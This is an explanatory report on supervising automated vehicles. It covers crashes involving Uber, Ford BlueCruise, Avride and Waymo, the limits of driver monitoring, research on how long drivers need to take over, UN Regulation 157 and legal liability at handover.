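The machine and the operator should not be treated as independent safeguards. Uber's designers withheld hard braking because they expected the operator to step in, and the operator was supervising a car that had driven this route many times. The case is extreme, since few supervisors watch television at work, but firing careless operators would not solve the underlying problem. The NTSB warns in its general guidance, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, that complacency can affect safety drivers and lead to distraction.

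### Two Ford drivers and three stationary cars

In early 2024, two Ford owners crashed while using the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system. In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph at night hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stationary cars at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing both cars' drivers. In both crashes, the Ford didn't brake or swerve, and the Ford's driver didn't intervene.

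The crashes closely resembled the test-track experiments. In each, a car ahead swerved around the stationary vehicle moments before the Ford reached it. Attentive human drivers had just enough time to get out of the way, though one lost control and hit a barrier.

Ford designed its cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph, to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges that the sensors mistake for stopped cars. The separate emergency braking system brakes only when the radar and the camera strongly agree. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to react to a stationary car at such speeds at night.

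The driver was therefore the only protection against hitting a stopped car on a fast, dark road. Ford's manual tells drivers to watch the road but does not mention the 65 mph rule. The NTSB concluded that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either crash. But a conscientious driver who doesn't know about the rule can't tell when her attention matters most.

In San Antonio, the driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's screen. He spent four of the last five seconds before impact looking at the screen. He looked at the road three times, never for more than 0.4 seconds, and the last time was 0.2 seconds before impact. At 75 mph, with 1.5 seconds to react and firm braking, he would have needed about 130 metres to stop, so he had to notice the Honda nearly four seconds before impact.

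The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone. She had also set a speed 27 mph above the limit. Ford's speed-limiting feature would have capped that at 20 mph over, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it.

The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers' failure to respond and their overreliance on the system, with alcohol as a further cause in Philadelphia. It also criticised Ford's design, including the speeds it allowed. Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. This doesn't contradict the NTSB's criticism, which concerns what the system does when it works as designed.

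### What driver monitoring catches and misses

Carmakers have two main ways to check that a driver is supervising. The older one measures the small forces that a hand exerts on the steering wheel. It is cheap, but it reveals little about attention, and some drivers ignore its warnings. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car's partial automation was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

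The newer method uses a camera aimed at the driver's face. Software estimates the direction of the head and eyes and assigns each glance to a zone, such as the windscreen, the screen or the footwell. If the driver looks away from the road for too long, the car shows a warning or sounds a chime, then gives stronger warnings. As a last step, Ford's system slows the car to about 6 mph or stops it.

Timing each look away from the road works well when a driver looks away continuously for a long time. The San Antonio driver received two warnings for this in the last 30 seconds before the crash, and each presumably brought his eyes back to the road, but only briefly. In the final five seconds, the system rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, because each glance at the road reset its timer.

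Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, sets stricter conditions for its top ratings:

| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous look away before a warning | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Warning after 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count of short looks | 0.2 seconds resets the only timer | 2 seconds |
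| Phone held at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

Ford's limit is long for motorway speeds. At 75 mph, a car covers about 167 metres in five seconds, more than the San Antonio driver needed to stop. A three-second limit still allows 100 metres of travel. The rule on repeated glances would probably have produced another warning in San Antonio, though perhaps only in the last few seconds.

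In the Philadelphia crash, the system recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, but a picture taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone there. The system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen, because the camera sits on the steering column and can't see an object in front of it.

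Better cameras and software can fix that, but they can't as easily detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else, or one who sees the stopped car and expects the machine to brake. Ford's monitor also wasn't designed to detect drunkenness or drowsiness. A separate feature checks the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it works only when the driver is steering.

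The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require systems that count repeated glances and recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight.

### Sixteen crashes with an operator in the seat

In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a company that tests automated cars in Texas and carries passengers through Uber's app. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 16 crashes, one with an alleged minor injury. Avride's cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead and struck objects that partly blocked the lane. In every crash the system was driving and an operator was in the driver's seat.

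According to Carrier Management (2026), Avride replied that its operators were trained, that most of the cars were moving slowly and that other road users had set off many of the events. This reply does not explain why the operators did not prevent the crashes, and NHTSA did not report what the operators were doing at the time.

Avride gave a partial explanation in August, when it recalled the software in 223 vehicles. In the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), it admits that its cars could veer or merge towards a vehicle in the next lane with so little warning that the operator had too little time to intervene. The software could make these errors with high confidence, so they were undetected failures of the kind described earlier. (Avride counts 21 incidents in NHTSA's inquiry, not 16.)

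An operator may have very little time to catch a bad lane change. Two cars of ordinary width, each in the middle of its own lane, are about 1.7 metres apart. If one moves sideways at a metre per second, as in a normal lane change, they touch after about 1.7 seconds. An operator who needs 1.5 seconds to react has about 0.2 seconds to decide that something is wrong. During that time, the bad lane change looks just like a good one, because the system might still yield.

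A driver knows what she intends to do, but someone supervising an automated car has to guess what it will do. If she takes the wheel whenever she is unsure, she will interrupt many safe manoeuvres and may cause crashes of her own. If she waits until she is sure, she may be too late to prevent a crash. Even a perfectly attentive supervisor faces this choice when the car makes a sudden error.

Avride corrected the lane-change behaviour in updates that reached all its cars by late April 2026. It then began adding a collision warning for the operators who supervise the cars. The warning can help only if it detects conflicts that the driving software has missed.

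The 16 crashes don't show how often Avride's operators fail, because the operators may have prevented hundreds of others. To estimate the share they missed, NHTSA would also need to count their successful interventions. Avride examined its records of interventions and near misses before the recall, so at least some of this data exists.

### Helpers in a distant office

A remote helper who advises driverless cars does not watch one car continuously, so boredom is less of a problem. But she joins a situation halfway through, without having seen the previous minute of traffic, and has to work out what is happening from the information the car sends her.

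The best-documented error is the wrong answer, mentioned earlier, that a remote helper gave a Waymo car near an Austin school bus in January 2026. The car had sent the helper, who was in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the car waited, another vehicle passed the bus. The helper then answered "No", according to the NTSB, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

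A human backup is supposed to prevent mistakes, but here the car waited for help and the human helper gave it a wrong answer. That answer almost certainly contributed, because the car didn't move until it received the answer. The software was also partly responsible, because it let the car go after a single reply.

One reply may not be enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose the software estimates a 50% chance that the bus's signals are active, and helpers answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. If a helper answers "No", there is still a 1% chance that the signals are active. If passing a bus with children around it is a thousand times worse than waiting needlessly, the car should move only when that chance is below 0.1%, so it should ask a second person or keep waiting.

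The NTSB's findings on the Austin case are preliminary and establish the order of events but not the probable cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reported that the investigation was still open in March, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The helper's error can't account for all of Waymo's school-bus violations, since the company had already traced earlier ones to its prediction software. According to The Straits Times, NHTSA's November inquiry will also look for the causes of the violations that followed the recall. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about the use of remote helpers more generally.

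Delay affects the two kinds of remote work differently. If a person steers the car from an office and the pictures arrive 0.3 seconds late, a car at 30 mph moves four metres before each one reaches her. If she only answers questions from a stopped car, a delay of that length hardly matters. But even a correct answer can be out of date when it arrives, for example if a bus driver has switched on the red lights since the car sent its question. The car can reduce this risk by checking the scene again before it moves.

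Missing context is harder to fix. A driver at the scene can lean forward to see past another vehicle, hear children or notice a parent holding out an arm. A remote helper has only the information that the car's sensors and the company's screens provide. If the screen lets her answer only "yes" or "no", she also can't tell the software how unsure she is.

Remote helpers are more useful when they don't have to act quickly. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a helper in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the stationary car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. By then the child had walked to the side of the road. Cruise's robotaxi, by contrast, pulled over by itself with a pedestrian underneath. Requiring a car to stay still after hitting someone until a person has checked the scene would make good use of human judgement without the need for a fast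 response.

### Remove the supervisor, or help her?

Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, gave up on human supervision more than a decade ago and concentrated on cars that need no human driver. Around 2013, it had let employees use an experimental system that drove on highways while they watched the road and stood ready to take over. Cameras in the cars filmed some of them using their phones, putting on makeup or sleeping. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that people who had lost track of what was happening found it hard to take over.

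Supporters of supervision can reply that Google tried it without modern driver monitoring. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problem. They would very likely have interrupted the operator who was watching a television show in Tempe, and Euro NCAP's rules would have made it harder for both Ford drivers to stay distracted.

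*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, objects more broadly to treating people as the weak part of the system. It argues that variability in human performance is indispensable, because few of the usual safety measures would work without people who adapt. Crash investigators mostly see cases where a supervisor failed to adapt, so their reports probably make supervision as a whole look worse than it is.

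Both replies have some merit, but neither accounts for the track experiments or the Avride recall. Monitoring can get drivers to look at the road again, but it hasn't been shown to make them expect a failure, and it can't give them more time to react when the machine swerves. The case for supervision is therefore strongest where errors develop slowly and are easy to recognise, and weakest where the machine is usually right and its rare errors are sudden.

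The roles could also be reversed, so that the person drives and the machine, which does not get bored, monitors her. In a simulator study with 91 people, de Winter and colleagues tested designs in which an eye-tracking camera activates the automation when the driver is distracted.

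## How long does a driver need to take back control?

When a Level 3 car issues a takeover request, the driver may be reading, and she has limited time to respond. In simulator experiments, drivers take an average of just under three seconds to start braking or steering after the request. The slowest drivers take several times as long, so the average is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give.

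### From the alert to the first action

Suppose the car in the imaginary drive detects that it can't handle the mattresses and sounds an alarm while the commuter is reading email on her phone. She has to notice the alarm, look up, put down the phone, understand the scene, decide what to do and act.

Some of these steps overlap, since she can reach for the wheel while still working out why the lane is blocked. In a 2014 experiment by Christian Gold and Klaus Bengler, drivers looked at the road 0.7 to 0.9 seconds after the request and touched the wheel after 1.5 to 1.8 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint's 2025 review of 100 articles, cites experimental evidence that drivers take about the same time to get physically ready in different traffic situations. If so, differences in takeover time between situations come mostly from how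 long drivers need to understand the scene and choose a response.

Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate action, which they define as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. A driver can do either before she understands the scene, so a short takeover time may mean only that an alarm startled her into braking.

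The time budget also has to cover the manoeuvre itself. Dividing the stopping-distance formula by the speed gives the shortest budget that lets a driver stop before an obstacle:

time budget = t + v / (2a)

Here t is the takeover time, v the speed and a the deceleration. For a car travelling at 130 km/h and braking at 7 m/s², the second term is 2.6 seconds. A driver who takes three seconds to brake therefore needs a time budget of at least 5.6 seconds.

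### A tablet, a crash ahead and seven seconds

Many later researchers copied an experiment that Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) ran in a BMW driving simulator and reported in *Take over!*. The simulated car drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. The researchers told the 32 participants, all BMW employees, that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a request. They also gave the participants a visual search task on a screen to keep their eyes off the road.

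After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash blocking the right-hand lane. At that moment, the simulator sounded a tone and showed a symbol on the instrument panel. Half the participants were five seconds (167 metres) from the crash, and the other half were seven seconds (233 metres) away. They could brake or change lanes. A separate group drove the same route by hand, without an alarm.

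| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to the first action of either kind | 2.1 s | 2.9 s |
| Mean time to brake | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Mean time to steer | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Mean time left after the first action | 2.9 s | 4.1 s |

Drivers given two extra seconds to take back control waited 0.8 seconds longer before acting, which left them 1.2 more seconds for the manoeuvre. Drivers without the extra time generally drove worse afterwards.

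Even the shorter budget of five seconds gave the average driver enough time to stop. At 120 km/h, the braking term in the formula is 2.4 seconds, so the driver had to start braking within 2.6 seconds. Drivers took 2.06 seconds on average, which left about half a second to spare. A driver who started braking too late could avoid the crash only by steering.

With five seconds available, the people who drove by hand acted after about 1.2 seconds, excluding one driver whom the researchers left out for moving before the crash was visible. The difference of almost a second is a rough estimate of how much longer people take to act when they haven't been driving. It is based on just four manual drivers, but they had no alarm to help them, which should have made the gap smaller.

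Later experiments usually gave drivers seven seconds to take back control, but this was never proven to be a safe minimum. Gold and colleagues tested only two time budgets, and drivers given seven seconds still performed worse than people who had been driving all along. The participants were also young, with a mean age of 28, and worked for a carmaker.

### Drivers who were not hurried

Most takeovers need not be emergencies. A car that can drive itself only on motorways must return control to the driver when it leaves one, and it can predict the exit minutes ahead. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) therefore tested takeovers with no crash ahead and no deadline. In a simulator, 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system while the car drove at 70 mph, and resumed control when it prompted them.

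Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At 70 mph, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers who were reading responded more slowly than those who were monitoring the car, and their times varied more. The requests to take over came after only 30 to 45 seconds of automated driving, so a long absence from driving can't explain the slowest times.

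The 25.7 seconds may reflect that driver's choice more than the driver's ability. Someone with no deadline can finish a paragraph, fold the newspaper and check the mirrors before taking over. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites a review of earlier experiments in which Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers without time pressure typically took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than those under pressure.

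Urgent tests measure how fast people can act when they must, but some of those people act before they are ready. In unhurried tests, people have time to prepare properly, but the measured times also include some dawdling. The time a driver needs for a safe takeover is probably somewhere in between.

Eriksson and Stanton warn against using results from emergencies to decide how much notice drivers get before routine handovers. A driver who gets only seven seconds' notice of a motorway exit may brake harshly or swerve. That would be acceptable to avoid a crash, but on an open road it creates a new danger.

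### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 mean takeover times, one for each group or condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

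Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways, because each has a different weakness. They first compared pairs of conditions from the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a phone. Little else differs within a pair, so these comparisons can identify causes, but some included only four or five studies. They then looked for correlations across all 520 means, which uses far more data but risks mistaking one cause for another. Finally, they used all the data to fit a statistical model that estimated the effects together and allowed for each study having generally fast or slow drivers.

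Takeover times were somewhat longer in studies with older participants. But experiments that compared young and old drivers directly found no consistent difference, and age had no significant effect in the combined model. The correlation may have arisen because researchers who recruited older people also tended to run different kinds of tests.

The table gives the main effects in seconds. The last column compares each condition with a typical experiment in the model, in which the driver did a visual task without holding a device, heard an alarm and had to act urgently. The model's estimate for that case was 2.15 seconds.

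| Condition | Average effect within experiments | Effect in the combined model |
|---|---|---|
| More time available, or low urgency | +1.35 | +1.28 |
| Holding a device | +1.33 | +0.56 |
| Visual task without holding a device | +0.29 | +0.20 |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 | Not included |
| Alert with sound | −1.41 (compared with a visual alert alone) | −0.51 (compared with no sound) |
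| Alert with vibration | −1.41 (compared with a visual alert alone) | −0.35 (added to sound) |
| Other traffic to take into account | +0.49 | +0.43 |

The within-experiment figures for sound, vibration and traffic each come from five or fewer studies. The same is true of the finding that drivers with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers with no other task.

Holding a phone delays a driver more than looking at a screen does, probably because she has to put the phone down and move her arms. Gold and colleagues found no significant difference between a hand-held tablet and a fixed screen, but had only 28 usable participants. In the model, effects multiply, so low urgency, other traffic and a phone in the driver's hand together raise the estimate from 2.15 to about 5.2 seconds.

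Older people process information more slowly, so the lack of an age effect is surprising. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't have to, or by getting less absorbed in other tasks. Age may still matter in some situations. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, in which the drivers were reading and had plenty of time, older drivers took 4.3 seconds on average and younger ones 3.6.

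Typical published takeover times are probably shorter than real owners would need. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and people took over about one second faster the second time than the first. An owner whose car issues an urgent request once a year will be closer to a first-time participant. Participants also knew that they were in an experiment about automated driving.

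Published average takeover times also leave out drivers who never responded, since they have no takeover time. Only five of the studies used real cars. Takeovers in California road tests were faster, averaging about 1.1 seconds across 1,143 cases, according to Liang and colleagues. But a test driver who is already watching the road has fewer steps to complete than a commuter reading email.

Zhang and colleagues say their analysis can't establish a safe time budget, because crashes depend on unusually slow drivers rather than on the mean takeover time. They recommend banning hand-held tasks where takeovers may be urgent, and giving drivers more time instead of inventing new alarms.

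### Why the average misleads

Takeover times have a long tail. Nobody can respond in less than zero seconds, but a driver who has dropped her phone or misunderstood the alarm can take ten or twenty. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has this shape. If the mean is m and the standard deviation is s, then:

σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²)

μ = ln(m) − σ²/2

share of drivers slower than t = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)

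If the mean is 3 seconds and the standard deviation is 2 seconds, σ is about 0.61 and μ is about 0.91. The share of drivers who need more than 7 seconds is then 1 − Φ(1.70), or about 4 in 100, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The table shows the time budget needed to leave out fewer drivers, and how far a car travels in that time at 130 km/h.

| Drivers who have not acted in time | Time budget | Distance at 130 km/h |
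|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2.5 s | 90 m |
| 1 in 20 | 6.8 s | 240 m |
| 1 in 100 | 10.2 s | 370 m |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16.3 s | 590 m |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23.8 s | 860 m |

These budgets cover only the first action. If the driver also has to stop before an obstacle, each needs another 2.6 seconds.

The figures depend on how much takeover times are assumed to vary. Within a single experiment, where everyone does the same task, the standard deviation is often between 1 and 1.8 seconds. With a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds, only about 1 driver in 80 would need more than seven seconds. But real drivers and situations vary more than those in one experiment, and no simulator study is large enough to measure the slowest driver in 10,000. That driver may be asleep or ill, in which case no realistic amount of warning will help.

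Slow responses are rare, but a large fleet would still produce many of them. With the original figures, about 1.1% of drivers have not acted after ten seconds. If 100,000 cars each issued one request a month, about 1,100 of those requests would still be unanswered after ten seconds. A Level 3 car must therefore be able to cope routinely with a driver who does not respond.

### Fixed or adaptive budgets

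Researchers do not agree on how much time a driver should get to take back control. In the studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate, recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in speed. One team found seven seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. The researchers' aims also matter, because enough time to prevent a crash may still feel rushed. Elderly participants in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15.

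More time helps only up to a point. In a 2024 experiment at 60 km/h, drivers who had 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds to take control acted after an average of 2.1, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.1 seconds, respectively. The drivers who had 15 seconds did not use the extra time to prepare before acting. A very early request may also look like a false alarm, because the driver looks up and sees an ordinary road, and it makes her less ready if she then returns to her email.

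Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in the published version of their review, describe this as an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the budget grows beyond what the driver needs and then worsen when it becomes unnecessarily long. The shape is plausible, but it is a qualitative summary of studies with different roads, tasks and measures, and does not say where the peak is. They propose setting the budget separately for each takeover:

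time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

For example, the combined model of Zhang and colleagues predicts a takeover time of about 5.2 seconds after a routine request for a driver holding a phone in traffic, and 3.1 seconds for one listening to the radio on a clear road. Adding a five-second buffer would give the first driver about 10 seconds' warning and the second about 8. The buffer has to cover both the manoeuvre and errors in the prediction. Those errors could be large, because the model predicts group averages and an individual may be far from the average.

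*Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang's 2026 doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, develops the proposal with simulator experiments. She predicts takeover time from the driver's spare mental capacity and traits such as trust in automation and attitude to risk. A car would have to estimate these for its driver, and the failures of driver monitoring in Ford's cars suggest that this will be difficult.

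Liang limits the thesis to takeovers the car can predict, such as those at the end of a motorway section or before severe weather. She argues that the car needs an automated fallback for sudden obstacles. An adaptive budget can delay a request that would otherwise come too early, but it can't give the driver more warning than the car's sensors and maps allow.

### What the UN rules require

The main international rules for Level 3 cars are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). They cover "automated lane keeping systems", which drive on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The rules have been in force since January 2021, and the UN treaty record lists 57 parties. The maximum speed was 60 km/h until January 2023, when it rose to 130 km/h for systems that can change lanes by themselves when the driver fails to respond.

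A takeover under the regulation goes as follows:

1. **Automated driving.** The driver switches the system on, and it takes over the whole driving task. It continuously checks itself for faults.
2. **Transition demand.** The system issues this request, the regulation's term for a takeover request, before a planned event such as a motorway exit. It also issues one for an unplanned event that is likely to happen at some point but whose timing nobody knows. The examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck.
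3. **Transition phase.** The car switches off any film or game on its built-in screens and keeps driving while the driver prepares. It also operates whatever she needs in order to see and be seen, such as wipers and lights. She can take control at any time.
4. **Minimum risk manoeuvre.** If she does not respond, the car brings itself to a stop, which is how it reaches a minimal risk condition. It may not begin this manoeuvre until at least ten seconds after the demand, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.
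5. **Emergency manoeuvre.** If a collision is so close that gentle braking can't prevent it, the system acts at once. The threshold is a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared.

Ten seconds is longer than drivers get to take over in most experiments. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in that time. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 160 metres to stop. The car would therefore have to issue the takeover demand more than half a kilometre before a known hazard to stop in time without any help from the driver.

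The regulation does not require such foresight for every hazard, but it does require the system to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates. In Gold and colleagues' simulator, the driver had to avoid the crash, so their results don't show how often a car that meets the regulation would hit a stopped vehicle. They are more relevant to what happens when a hurried driver overrides a system that was already braking safely.

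Switching off the built-in screen removes one distraction, but the commuter can still read email on her phone. In the experiments, holding a phone slowed takeovers by more than a second.

In June 2025, regulators adopted a supplement to the text that restricts ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess an approaching vehicle's speed, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### The few cars on sale

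Few private buyers have been able to use these rules. In Germany, BMW has offered a Level 3 system on the 7 Series, and Mercedes-Benz on the S-Class and the electric EQS. S&P Global reported that both companies are now cutting back.

Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten seconds to take over, according to Liang. In that time a car travels 264 metres at the Mercedes system's top speed of 95 km/h, and 167 metres at BMW's limit of 60 km/h. The permitted 130 km/h is much more demanding, because the distance covered in ten seconds grows in proportion to speed and the braking distance grows with the square of speed.

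So few Level 3 cars are in use on real roads that researchers can't observe how quickly their owners respond after months of uneventful automated driving. Nearly everything known about takeover time at Level 3 comes from people who spent an hour or two in a simulator.

### Who is responsible during the handover?

UN Regulation No. 157 governs how carmakers build the system and leaves the driver's duties to national law. German law allows the driver of a Level 3 car to turn her attention away from the traffic, but still treats her as the driver. Under the Road Traffic Act, she must remain alert enough to take over without delay when the system signals her to. She must also take over if she notices that the system can no longer be used as intended, or if this should be obvious to her.

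"Without delay" in German law means without culpable delay, so a court can allow for the time that a careful person needs. But the act doesn't specify a number of seconds, and takeover experiments show how hard it would be to choose one. A driver who takes eight seconds is slow by the standards of most simulator studies, but within the ten seconds that the UN rules allow. In a civil claim, the car's registered keeper is liable to an injured person regardless of fault, and the keeper's insurer may then try to recover the money from the carmaker if the system was defective.

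Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, due to take full effect in 2027, defines more clearly when the driver becomes responsible. While the system drives, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. This immunity lasts until the transition period ends, even if she has not touched the wheel by then. The company that obtained approval for the system is accountable to the regulator for its driving.

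A fast takeover can put a driver in a worse legal position than a slow one. If the commuter grabs the wheel after two seconds, before she understands why the officer is waving, she is driving and is responsible for the next steering movement. If she waits until the eighth second, the machine is responsible until then. Lawyers would need to know exactly when control passed, and the UN rules require every car to have a recorder that stores the exchanges between the system and the driver.

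### Could cars warn earlier?

Most of the evidence favours longer warnings where possible. Drivers act more calmly when they have more time, and more of the slower drivers can take over before it runs out. Some experiments already allow more time for routine handovers than for emergencies. *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation* gave drivers 45 seconds to take over at the end of an automated section, but 8 seconds after a sudden loss of sensors. Another simulator study, *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, gave 30 seconds to people who had been allowed to sleep in a reclined seat, and the car stopped if they did not respond.

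The objection is that a car can't warn of something it has not detected, and it may detect some hazards too late to hand over safely but early enough to stop. If its sensors reliably detect a stopped vehicle at 200 metres, a car travelling at 130 km/h is 5.5 seconds away. A driver would have to brake within about 3 seconds, and with the lognormal figures above, roughly four drivers in ten would be too late. The car could react in half a second, brake at 5 metres per second squared and stop after about 150 metres.

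Some warnings in current cars come far later than that. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes track or road tests in which two cars drifting out of their lane issued a takeover request only about half a second before they left it. Even the fastest group of drivers in the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected took 0.69 seconds on average to take over. If the system doesn't detect a failure, it issues no request.

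Better information would allow some sudden takeovers to be planned instead. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles. If the first car to meet the mattresses reported them, every car behind it could request a takeover a kilometre away or choose another route. The first car would still have no warning, and the report would have to be accurate, because false reports would lead drivers to ignore later requests.

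A car can also gain time by slowing down. It takes 10 seconds to cover 360 metres at 130 km/h and 16 seconds at 80 km/h. The UN rules already require the system to adapt its speed to the road and the weather, so it can slow down when it can't see as far, before it detects any hazard. This works best when the surrounding traffic slows too, because a car doing 80 km/h among others doing 130 km/h is a hazard.

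## How well do people drive just after taking over?

A driver can take over quickly and still drive badly. Suppose the commuter grabs the wheel two seconds after the alarm and swerves around the mattresses without noticing the police officer. An experimenter who measured only takeover time would record a quick success. Liang and colleagues call this "rush control", meaning that the driver has too little time to understand the scene before she must act. Other drivers start to respond but cannot continue. In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) describe an earlier experiment in which some drivers braked but could do nothing more to avoid a collision.

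In most simulator studies, drivers need 8 to 40 seconds to drive steadily again, much longer than the roughly three seconds they need to start braking or steering.

### Measuring the quality of a takeover

Researchers use several measures of quality, and each can mislead.

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate | Share of takeovers that end in a collision | Small experiments contain few crashes |
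| Minimum time to collision | How close the driver came to hitting something | An emergency stop scores well, even if the car behind would have hit her |
| Peak braking and steering | The most violent moment of the manoeuvre | Hard braking is sometimes the right response |
| Lane keeping | How much the car wanders within its lane | A driver who hasn't begun to steer can score well |
| Mirror checks | Whether the driver looks before changing lanes | She may look without seeing |
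| Stabilisation time | Time from the takeover until driving becomes steady | The answer depends on which signal researchers choose |

Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the car's speed towards it. A car 60 metres from a stalled truck, travelling at 30 metres per second, has two seconds left. Researchers usually measure lane keeping by the standard deviation of the car's position across the lane. If that is 0.2 metres, the car stays within about 0.4 metres of its average position 95% of the time.

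Peak braking and peak steering matter most in combination, because both use the same tyre grip:

√(braking² + sideways acceleration²) ≤ available grip

On dry asphalt, grip is about 9 metres per second squared. A driver who brakes at 7 has about 5.7 left for steering, and if she turns more sharply than that allows, the car slides.

### How long does steering take to settle?

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, tested 46 experienced drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds and reported results for 37. The simulated car drove itself at 70 mph on a three-lane motorway, then switched off the automation and left the driver in control for a minute. It did this after every six minutes of automated driving on one drive, and on another whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for at least ten seconds.

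On both drives, people made few steering corrections in the first ten seconds and a great many over the next 10 to 15. Their steering became steady only after 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph, a car covers more than 300 metres in ten seconds and about 1.2 kilometres in 40.

The car hardly wandered during those first ten seconds, more likely because it was still following the line the automation had left it on than because the drivers were driving well. The wandering seems to have begun when they started to steer.

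Drivers coped better when the car handed over control at a regular time than when it did so only if they were looking away from the road. With regular handovers, they slowed down less, to an average minimum of 29.5 metres per second, compared with 26.5. They also kept their eyes on the road more steadily, whereas the gaze of drivers who had been looking away remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. Predictability may not explain all of the difference, because drivers in the other condition were always looking away when they got control back.

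Gruden and colleagues found shorter times on city streets. They pooled 704 takeovers from two simulator experiments, one with 30 drivers and the other with 28. The drivers played a number puzzle on a phone until a tone and a countdown gave them five seconds' notice to take over. The researchers treated a signal as stable once its average no longer differed significantly from any later reading.

| Signal | Time after takeover when it stabilised |
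|---|---|
| Looking away from the road | 2 s |
| Braking | 2 s |
| Pupil size, a sign of mental load | 6 s |
| Steering | 8 s |
| Speed | 8 to 10 s |
| Heart rate | 10 s or more |
| Skin conductance, a sign of stress | Not within the period measured |

The drivers looked at the road almost immediately but stayed tense even after the car was moving steadily. Gruden and colleagues suspect that a driver who is still tense would respond worse to a second surprise, but they didn't test this.

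The eight seconds from the city experiments and the 35 to 40 seconds from Leeds can both be right. The last readings in the city experiments began 12 seconds after the takeover, when the Leeds drivers were still making their burst of corrections, so the method could not have detected drivers settling that slowly. The city drivers also drove more slowly and got plenty of practice, with 8 or 16 takeovers each.

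Other experiments that Gruden and colleagues review produced a wide range of times. Kim and colleagues asked drivers to say "stable" once they felt in full control, which took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds in three experiments. In another experiment, about a quarter of the drivers spent more than ten seconds of every minute outside their lane for over five minutes.

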